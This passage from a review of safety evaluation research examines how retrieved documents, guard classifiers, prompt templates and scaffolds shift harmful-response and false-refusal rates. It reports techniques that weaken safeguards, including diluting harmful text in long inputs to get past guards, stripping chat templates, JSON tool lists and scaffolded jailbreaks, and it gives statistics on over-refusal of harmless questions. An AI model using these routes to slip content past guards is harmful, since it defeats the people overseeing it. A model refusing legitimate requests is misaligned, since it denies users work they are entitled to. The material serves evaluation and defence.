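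The two studies defined "harmless" differently. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only when two judges agreed, then checked those documents by hand to remove false alarms. A document that one judge missed would have stayed in the safe group, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained parts of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model check every on-topic set, and kept a question only if its set did not even partly answer it.

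The questions also differed, and this may matter more. Many of An and colleagues' questions are requests to write something, such as a guide or a misleading speech, which a model can do with whatever material it has. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded such requests. Each of their questions asks for information from a particular article, so if the article is missing, a model that follows its instructions has nothing to report. They also excluded requests for legal, medical and other specialised advice. An and colleagues included these, and a harmless article on contract law could easily lead a model to give legal advice that their rules forbid.

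Finally, no model appears in both studies. Nawal and colleagues tested three of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's models on other requests and documents, and their results suggest that the difference in models explains part of the disagreement. With pages that opposed the harmful act, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score rose from 1.97 to 2.90. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93, and Gemma-3-12B's fell slightly, from 2.02 to 1.97. The pattern was much the same with the on-topic Wikipedia articles, so Qwen's weakness is not limited to one set of questions. But Gemma's score reached 2.61 with neutral pages, which suggests that the definition of a harmless document also matters.

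Nobody has yet run both sets of questions on the same models with the same documents, so we don't know how much each difference contributes to the disagreement. Knowing that a document collection contains nothing dangerous may be enough assurance for a developer using one model but not another, and the developer can't tell which from the scores the models get when tested without documents.

### Better retrievers and worse safety scores

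If a model gives more harmful responses when it has the answer, then a retriever that finds the answer more often should make the pipeline less safe. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested retrievers on malicious queries. LLM2Vec placed a passage written for the query among its top five results for 82% of queries, and the older DPR did so for 34%. If a hypothetical model responded unsafely to 40% of requests when it had a matching passage and to 10% otherwise, the pipeline's rate of unsafe responses would be about 35% with LLM2Vec (0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 10%) and about 20% with DPR.

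The model and the collection are the same in both cases. A team that tested its pipeline with DPR would record the lower rate, and might credit the model's safety training when the retriever had failed to find documents. If the team later installed the better retriever to improve answers to ordinary questions, the unsafe response rate would rise with no change to the model. Teams cannot rely on retriever developers to prevent this. Two of the six retrievers, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, are built on language models that had received safety training, but BehnamGhader and colleagues found that little of it carried over to retrieval.

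BehnamGhader and colleagues also fed retrieved passages to three language models. With ten passages, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 67% of the malicious requests, compared with the 31.5% that An and colleagues found for unsafe document sets. The two tests used different questions and judges, but the documents probably account for much of the difference. An and colleagues counted a set of five documents as unsafe if even one was harmful, whereas most of BehnamGhader and colleagues' passages were harmful because they had planted passages written to answer the requests. The category "unsafe documents" is therefore too broad for a harmful-response rate measured on one collection to be applied to another.

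Yu and colleagues improved the search queries of their Llama-3.2-3B agent, which raised the share of relevant documents it found in its top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent's safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved slightly. This does not rule out the idea that better retrieval raises harm, because they measured the improvement on a fact-checking dataset. A retriever can get better at checking facts without finding more harmful answers, particularly in Wikipedia, where An and colleagues found few of them. The experiment does show that a general retrieval benchmark is a poor guide to the change in safety. To predict that change, a developer needs to know what the new retriever returns for harmful requests.

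A search agent complicates the calculation because the model influences which documents it receives. Zhan and colleagues compared plain retrieval, which always uses the user's request as the query, with agents that could answer without searching. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses was 16.2% alone, 44.3% with plain retrieval and 29.1% as an agent. The agent was safer than plain retrieval partly because it sometimes did not search. On ordinary harmful requests, agents were most harmful after issuing an unsafe query. The retriever's score on a fixed list of queries would not reflect this, since the agent writes its own queries.

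Retrieved documents can also cause false refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked models harmless questions along with three, five or seven documents, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and its refusals increased steeply with the number of harmful documents. Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. The model that is less likely to give unsafe answers may thus be the one that refuses users' harmless questions when the collection contains harmful text. Evaluations have to measure the rates of both unsafe answers and false refusals with documents present.

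### Whether the safest model stays the safest

An organisation choosing between models may not need an exact rate, as long as the model that scores as safer without documents is also safer with them. An and colleagues concluded that this is likely, since their rankings of the models with and without documents were mostly consistent. In the table above, three pairs of models tie without documents. Of the other 52 pairs, 43 keep their order when the models receive documents.

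That is a good result, but much of it comes from easy comparisons. Mistral-V0.2, Mistral-V0.3 and Zephyr-Beta were the three least safe models in both conditions, and every pair that includes one of them keeps its order. Among the eight models with bare rates below 4%, nine of the 25 pairs that do not tie are reversed, so the bare score does only somewhat better than chance. More troubling, three of the safest models tie at a bare rate of 0.3%, so a buyer could not use the bare score to choose among them. With documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is 1.0%, while those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are around 9%.

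Gemma-7B's rise to second place accounts for four of the nine reversals. An and colleagues tested how well each model used documents by asking it 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. The other ten models answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma-7B often responded that the documents contained nothing relevant when they did, and it presumably did the same with harmful questions. Its good safety score with documents is thus partly due to its poor use of them, and a version that used them better might well rank lower for safety.

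In the other study, all five of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's models answered more than 80% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document, so poor reading cannot explain the changes. Phi-4-14B was the safest both with and without documents, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, which agrees with An and colleagues' conclusion. But Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third place to last, both when the answer was available and when it was given on-topic articles. The models that used documents best on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the opposite, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

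Three further experiments allow the same check. Zhan and colleagues tested four models, whose rates of harmful responses ranged from 5.9% to 29.8% on the largest of three sets of requests. The models kept the same safety order with plain retrieval on all three sets, but the two safest swapped places on two of the sets when the models ran as search agents. Yu and colleagues scored five models on harmful web tasks. Qwen2.5-3B had the best safety score without retrieval but dropped to fourth with each of three search agents, while the other four models kept their order.

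In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, the models' scores without a page were much closer together, with seven of the eight between 1.68 and 2.02, and the safety ranking mostly did not hold once the models were given relevant pages. Gemma-3-12B went from least safe to third safest, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from second to sixth. Phi-4-mini, which scored 1.17 without a page, remained the safest.

These results support using bare scores to rule out a model like Zephyr-Beta, because a large gap between two models usually remains when documents are added. But bare scores are not enough to choose between models that all refuse nearly everything when tested alone, so the developer has to test those models with documents.

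### Newer and larger models

None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models because their questions would have breached commercial models' terms of service. They have invited researchers with internal access to commercial models to run the benchmark and publish the results.

The closest evidence comes from six older commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, o4-mini and a version of Claude Sonnet. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the harm scores of all six. The increase was less than 0.1 points for those three models but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more than the average for the open models. Claude Sonnet had scored 1.00 without a page, the lowest possible score. Models that all score 1.00 without documents may still score differently when they receive them.

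In Gemma 3, the only family that Yu and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models showed a smaller drop in refusals when Wikipedia was added, but the drop did not disappear. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, refused 82% of harmful web tasks alone and 24% with Wikipedia. The 27-billion-parameter model refused 91% alone and 70% with Wikipedia.

Training a model with retrieval in place may be more effective. Zhan and colleagues trained their Qwen-2.5-7B agent on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests while it had access to the search engine. They rewarded safe queries as well as safe and helpful responses. The agent's harmful response rate was 2.2%, compared with 32.4% for the agent trained only for accuracy, and it answered ordinary questions about equally well. It also searched less often when it received harmful requests, in 22% of cases instead of 73%.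 Its low harmful response rate therefore depends on both the model and its search behaviour, and might not hold in a pipeline that retrieves documents for every request.

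## Guard classifiers inside the pipeline

Documents that change how a model responds can also change how a guard classifies. Benchmarks usually give a guard a short request, or a request and a response. In a pipeline, the guard's input may also include several pages of retrieved documents, and the response may draw on them.

A developer can avoid part of this change by hiding the documents from the guard. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how developers on Amazon's cloud platform can mark the user's query so that the guard evaluates only that part of the prompt. AWS's reasoning is that the developer wrote the system prompt and the search results come from trusted sources. The input guard then receives the same kind of text as in its test, so its test score should better predict how it performs in the pipeline. But it does not receive the documents, and even harmless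 documents can lead a model to an unsafe response, as An and colleagues found with Wikipedia. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes another option, which is to check the retrieved documents separately.

### The same request with documents attached

She and colleagues measured how guards' classifications change when they do read the documents. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they turned into guards by giving them Llama Guard's classification prompt. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used BM25 to attach five Wikipedia passages to each. Every input guard classified every query twice, once alone and once with the passages.

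Eight language models responded to the queries with passages, producing 54,179 responses for testing output guards. Each guard classified each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and passages. The response was the same both times, so any change in the verdict came from the passages.

She and colleagues call such a change a flip. A guard's flip rate is the share of cases in which its verdict changes:

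flip rate = (number of cases where g(x) ≠ g(x with documents)) / (number of cases tested).

Input guards flipped their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and output guards did so in 8.4%. Among input guards, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, and Llama Guard 4 had the highest.

A flip is not always an error. The flip rate is cheap to calculate because it needs no correct labels, but for the same reason it counts a corrected mistake just like a new one. All 6,795 queries were harmful, so each input-guard flip from "unsafe" to "safe" adds a miss, and each flip in the other direction removes one. On average, 72% of the flips added a miss, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. For any single guard,

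rise in miss rate = flip rate × (share of flips that add a miss − share that remove one).

About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips turned a correct detection into a miss, so its miss rate rose by roughly 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 19 percentage points. Even the average rise of 7.3 points would matter for a good guard. If a guard missed 10% of harmful requests without documents and 17.3% with them, adding documents would let nearly three-quarters more harmful requests through to the model.

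If a guard started missing some requests but caught an equal number that it used to miss, its miss rate would stay the same. The pipeline's unsafe response rate could still change, because it depends on whether the guards and the model fail on the same requests.

She and colleagues could not calculate a miss rate for output guards because they had no correct labels for the responses. They labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 per guard, and found that 64% went from right to wrong. Some of these may have been false alarms on harmless responses, so we cannot tell from this figure how many more harmful responses got through. If the sample is representative, the documents lowered the output guards' accuracy by about 8.4% × (0.64 − 0.36), or two to three percentage points, which is much less than the 8.4% flip rate might suggest.

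She et al. repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from two benchmarks designed to provoke false refusals, and the documents changed input guards' verdicts in around 14% of cases. Llama Guard 4, the least stable input guard on harmful queries, was the most stable on these. The two GPT-oss guards, which had missed the fewest harmful queries, had the highest false alarm rates.

### Input guards and output guards

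The guards ranked differently as input and output guards. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate as an input guard and the highest, about 15%, as an output guard. Among the Llama Guards, version 3 was the most stable on requests and version 4 the least, but the order reversed on responses. GPT-oss-120B was more stable than GPT-oss-20B in both roles.

These rankings measure only stability. A guard that labelled everything safe would never flip, but it would miss all harmful content. Accuracy also depends on the guard's role. Most of the guards in *TRACE* judged prompts more accurately than final responses, so a developer who uses one guard in both positions needs a score for each.

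An output guard's flip rate also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had their lowest flip rates on responses from Gemma-7B, while GPT-oss-20B had its highest on them. She and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Because the effect of documents on an output guard varies in this way, a developer cannot account for it by adjusting the guard's score by a fixed amount, and the output guard also needs retesting when the base model is replaced.

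The documents also affect the output guard through the response. The guards changed their verdicts less often when the models wrote their responses from randomly chosen passages than when they wrote them from relevant ones. She and colleagues suggest that the responses based on random passages were more obviously safe or unsafe. If so, hiding the documents from the output guard would not fully restore its original test conditions, because the guard would still have to classify the less obvious responses that relevant documents produce.

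### Long inputs and context windows

She and her colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten. Most of the flips appeared with the first passage, and the researchers concluded that length was probably not the main cause. But the direction of the flips changed as passages were added. New misses made up 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips as an input guard with one passage and 94.7% with ten. Tracking only the flip rate can therefore understate how fast the miss rate rises.

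*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found a far larger effect with much longer inputs. It tested 15 guard settings (some guards have both a strict and a loose mode) on harmful and harmless samples placed inside harmless Wikipedia text, at total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, the guards detected 73% of harmful samples at the shortest length and 23% at the longest. The share of harmless samples they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would have noticed little change.

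Guards might miss more harmful content in longer inputs because of the length itself, or because the harmful part makes up less of the text. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also filled inputs of each length with repeated copies of the harmful sample. Detection then fell by 18 percentage points, compared with 51 when the filler was harmless, so most of the drop came from dilution. In another test on six guards, removing everything except the harmful sample raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of randomly chosen filler instead lowered it to 24.0%.

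Differences in text length, query placement and choice of guard may explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Ten of She and colleagues' passages come to perhaps 2,000 words, near the short end of Chen and colleagues' range. She and colleagues' template also put the query after the label "Question", whereas Chen and colleagues inserted samples at various points in running text. Guards also differ widely in how well they handle long text. Between 250 and 4,000 words, Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 55.5% to 9.1%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 83.7% to 81.3%. A developer could not have predicted a difference of that size from a score on short requests.

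Some inputs are too long for a guard to process. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can accept, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most queries with eight or more passages exceeded Llama Guard 2's window, so She and colleagues left that guard out of those tests. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on the guard of that name, most guard models use windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The jailbreak classifier in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a window of 512 tokens.

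At roughly four characters per token, five passages of 1,000 characters take up about 1,250 tokens, not counting the instructions and the question. If the software cuts the input to fit, the guard classifies only what remains. The template from She and colleagues puts the question last, so cutting the end could remove the request the guard is supposed to check, a problem that a benchmark of short requests cannot reveal.

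Long inputs can also stop a guard from returning a usable verdict. At 32,000 words, the test software could not interpret the output of four of Chen and colleagues' 15 guard settings in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases. The developer has to choose whether the pipeline blocks such requests, which risks false refusals, or lets them through, which risks misses.

### Partial remedies

She and colleagues tried two ways of making guards more stable. First, they let GPT-oss-120B reason longer before giving its verdict. This lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points as an input guard and 1.5 as an output guard. With the same setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases.

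They also rewrote the guards' prompts to explain that the text might contain retrieved documents, which the guard should ignore. The new prompt lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but only slightly. Better wording might do more, but these results give developers no reason to assume that such an instruction will be enough.

Chen and colleagues had more success against dilution when they split the input into pieces. The guard classifies each piece separately, and the software labels the whole input unsafe if the guard flags any piece. Meta recommends the same approach for prompts longer than its classifier's window. Chen and colleagues set the piece size based on the input's length and whether it was a request or a response. Across six guards, the average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items detected with the share of flags that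 are correct, rose from 64.9 to 82.0 on their main test. PolyGuard-7B, which already classified long inputs fairly well, gained only about two points.

Splitting takes more computation, and each piece gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless inputs that contain twenty pieces. A developer who adds splitting therefore needs to measure the false refusal rate again.

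### How much a guard adds

An end-to-end test avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs, but a good result doesn't reveal how much the guard contributed. The model may have refused most of the harmful requests itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show that testers can separate the two kinds of refusal at no extra cost. When the input guard blocks a request, the pipeline returns a fixed message instead of a model response. Counting that message gives the number of guard blocks, and a judge can identify the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. Then

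guard's share of refusals = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

Zhang and colleagues placed a guard called WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. The guard's share depended almost entirely on what it received:

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
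| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row could never arise for a deployed guard, because only the tester has the plain version of the request. Zhang and colleagues trace the mistake to the design of the test software, which can fail to distinguish the text sent to the pipeline from the text recorded in the benchmark. A developer who read only the resulting safety score might conclude that the guard was very accurate.

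The guard's share counts refusals, not all of which prevent harm. An input guard acts first, so its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. Testers have to run the same requests without the guard to find out what it changes. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that when the guard read the requests as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 but reduced the number of harmful responses by only 9 to 20.

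Their results also provide a small test of the independence estimate, calculated below by multiplying the model's harmful response rate without the guard by the share of requests that the guard let through. The two request styles are different rewrites of the same benchmark requests.

| Model and request style | Harmful responses without guard | Requests passed by guard | Independence estimate | Measured with guard |
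|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first style | 57% | 72% | 41% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, second style | 39% | 70% | 27% | 25% |
| Pixtral-12B, first style | 60% | 72% | 43% | 44% |
| Pixtral-12B, second style | 51% | 70% | 36% | 31% |

The estimates are all within seven percentage points of the measured rates, some too high and some too low. With only 100 requests per test, much of the difference could be chance. The conditions strongly favored multiplying the component rates, though, because both rates came from the same requests, in the form that the pipeline received. The failure rates were also very high, and correlation distorts the estimate far more when failures are rare.

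Separating the guard's refusals from the model's can also reveal a guard that contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues compared two guards in front of InternVL3-8B, one that received the model's whole input and one that received only a harmless part of it. The pipelines refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, respectively, but the first guard issued 99 of those refusals and the second issued none. A guard that receives only harmless content also blocks no harmless requests, so its false alarm rate of zero can make it look accurate.

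The difference was clear with Pixtral-12B, whose harmful response rate was 60% without a guard and 2% with a guard that received the whole input. With two guards that received only the harmless part, the rates were 59% and 61%. A developer who had tested the pipeline only with InternVL3-8B could switch to Pixtral-12B and lose nearly all of the protection, even though the guard had not changed.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that testing a model without its deployment filters can cause the opposite error and overstate the pipeline's risk.

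Even a sound measurement of a guard's contribution may not stay valid for long. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon periodically updates the models behind its guards without any action by the customer, so the guard in a pipeline may differ from the one the developer tested. The document advises customers to keep testing.

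## Prompt templates and scaffolds

A prompt template adds instructions and labels to the user's request and any retrieved documents, and sets the order of the pieces. A scaffold, which is code that splits, repeats or chains a model's calls, adds its own prompts and can change the task. For example, it may have the model break a question into parts in one call, then answer one part in the next without seeing the rest.

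### System prompts and the willingness to refuse

A developer who adds "refuse requests that may enable harm" to a system prompt probably hopes the model will get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may simply refuse more of both. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

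d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) calculated discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) for 13 models, using eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of detail. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

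In the study, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, averaged about 2.37. At that value, lowering the refusal threshold c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The estimate is rough for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests. Each prompt also had a single priority, whereas deployed system prompts usually have many.

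How much a system prompt changes refusals depends heavily on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 36 questions about protein design under four system prompts. A third of the questions were about ordinary human proteins, so some of the refusals were false refusals.

| Model | Refusals with no system prompt | Refusals when told to refuse if in doubt |
|---|---|---|
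| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Nova Pro refused no requests without a system prompt, but with the restrictive prompt it refused more than Sonnet 4.6 did. The Claude models' refusal rates were stable across system prompts, though this may have little to do with the models themselves. Most of their refusals came as content-filter messages from Anthropic's API, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that a filter ahead of the model probably made the decision. If so, the same models might respond much more to the system prompt when accessed through a different interface.

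The choice of judge model also affected the result. One of the three judge models labelled many long, substantive answers as non-responses. Counting those labels as refusals made DeepSeek R1 appear to refuse less often under the restrictive prompt (77.2%) than with no prompt (93.3%), the opposite of what the table shows.

The length of a system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses requests outside its role. *OffTopicEval* (2025) added the eight paragraphs of a system prompt one at a time. Accuracy on questions within the assistant's role barely changed, but refusals of requests outside it changed considerably. Qwen-3-30B's refusal rate for disguised off-topic requests, for example, rose from 2.5% to 23.5%. A team that shortened its prompt and repeated only the accuracy tests would not notice any resulting drop in refusals.

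### The layout around a request

Chat models take input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Some safety training seems to depend on these markers. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which STAR-1, a reasoning model with safety training, refused malicious requests in the standard template but complied with them when the researchers removed it. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

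Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested a larger change in prompt layout. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests both as a chatbot and as an agent with a role description, tool-use instructions and a list of available tools. It refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues added the role description, instructions and tool list one by one and measured how well the model's internal activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC was 0.927 for the chatbot, 0.933 with the role description, 0.891 with the instructions added and 0.740 with the tool list as well. With extra text of about the same length but no tools, it was 0.916. Rewriting the tool list from JSON, a structured data format, into plain text raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.885. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful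 words with invented ones raised it only to 0.776. The drop therefore came mostly from the format of the tool list, not the content of the tool descriptions. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

A safeguard that uses a plain-text list of the tools to decide whether to refuse, and the JSON version to run them, raised average refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. A model's safety score as a chatbot would give a developer little reason to suspect that the layout of a tool list affects refusals.

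### Six models in three scaffolds

All these experiments changed the text around a single call. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared direct calls with three scaffolds, using six models as they stood in February 2026 and 60,112 scored responses. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which limits the freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The scaffolds were:

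- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools;
- multi-agent, in which a second call criticises the first response and the model may revise it;
- map-reduce, in which one call splits the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The meaning of a "safe" response differs across the four benchmarks, which measured social bias (BBQ), truthfulness about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinions) and refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful).

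On average, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as equivalent, and ReAct and multi-agent both met that standard. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or one additional failure for every 14 questions.

The averages look different once they are split by benchmark. The table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points:

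| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold is "equivalent" to direct calls only because a gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of a loss on BBQ. The averages also depend on how many questions each benchmark contributes. If each benchmark had equal weight, the map-reduce scaffold's loss would be 5.2 points.

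The improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of those requests are harmless. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's false refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which raises the score. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

ReAct's small average effect provides limited reassurance. The model had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and it used a tool in about a quarter of the recorded runs. The other runs were single calls with a different prompt.

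### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. Gringras traced the answer options through 150 recorded map-reduce runs. The call that split the task received them 75 times. The first worker never received them, the second did in 3 of 148 cases, and the third in 5 of 125. The workers were therefore mostly answering open questions, and the final call, which again had the full question, had to match their answers to the options.

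Removing options can change a score considerably. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in both formats:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. They also can't explain the map-reduce loss on their own, because BBQ and TruthfulQA scores were higher without answer options, but map-reduce lowered both.

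Gringras therefore put the options back into the workers' prompts and repeated 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with each of five models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

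Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, while Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

Additional calls don't seem to cause the remaining loss. In another test, a chain of four calls with neutral instructions changed each model's BBQ score by less than four points. The same four calls with forceful instructions to check for bias lowered the score for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Forceful instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. Scaffolds with the same structure can therefore have opposite effects on measured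 safety because of a few sentences in a reviewing prompt.

### Opposite effects on different models

On sycophancy, map-reduce appeared to do almost nothing on average. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion on the same questions:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
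| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Opus and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points, an interaction effect on the additive scale. A buyer who chose Opus for its direct score would get the third-best model in a map-reduce pipeline.

One possible cause is how each model splits the task. Half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases when its sub-questions mentioned them, and in 46.0% when they didn't. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the questions in the two groups differ, so it doesn't show that the mentions made Opus agree more often.

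### Why a small share of variance can hide a large risk

Gringras also estimated how much each possible source contributed to the variation across all the results. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%. A small share of the variance does not show that the scaffold's effects are small, so this result does not justify skipping scaffold tests.

About 74% of all responses were safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The average scores of the four conditions range from 68.6% to 75.9%, and their variance is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of the total. This small share and the 7.3-point loss are calculated from the same data.

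The share of variance explained is even less suitable for rare failures. If two equally large groups of requests have unsafe response rates of 0% and 1%, the difference between the groups accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, though an organisation could decide whether to release the pipeline based on that difference.

The scaffold's 0.5% also leaves out how its effect varied with the benchmark (another 1.5%) and with the model (another 0.5%). In the most extreme case, DeepSeek scored 47.5 points higher on TruthfulQA in its best scaffold than in its worst. The benchmark's large share mostly reflects how much harder some tests are than others, which doesn't help a developer choose a scaffold. With direct calls, models gave safe responses to 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions.

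### One number for a model's safety

Buyers might still want a single safety score for each model, averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how far the differences between such averages would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error)).

V(model) is the variance of the models' underlying average scores. V(error) is the additional variance from models responding differently to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. If G is 1, the differences between composite scores are entirely stable, and if G is 0, they come entirely from the choice of tests.

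Gringras estimated G at 0.251, using the five models with complete data. V(model) was about 0.00069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. Together with G, this implies an error standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If these estimates are right, a gap of a few points between two composite scores is due more to the tests than to differences between the models.

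The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so a composite score could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable for comparing models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. An earlier version of Gringras's project page reported a G of 0.00 from 62,808 responses. The final analysis excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the wrong model had answered or the response was empty. Gringras calculates that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G to about 0.51. Even a high G would support only comparisons between models' averages, not estimates of how often one model responds unsafely in one scaffold.

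### From benchmark questions to harmful requests

Users rarely give an assistant lettered options, so a deployed map-reduce pipeline would usually have none to lose. It might lose other information, such as the context that makes a request harmful, but Gringras did not test this. The study also excluded retrieval and did not measure help with weapons or cyberattacks. Scoring is another weakness, since a keyword-based method of detecting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras is the sole author and built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. The main result does not depend on that model, because the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points without it. However, nobody has yet repeated the study with independent software.

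*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some scientific agent scaffolds increased compliance with harmful requests, while others made little difference or reduced it. The largest changes appeared with an automated attack that repeatedly revises a request. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38% to 60% when the same model ran inside a scaffold.

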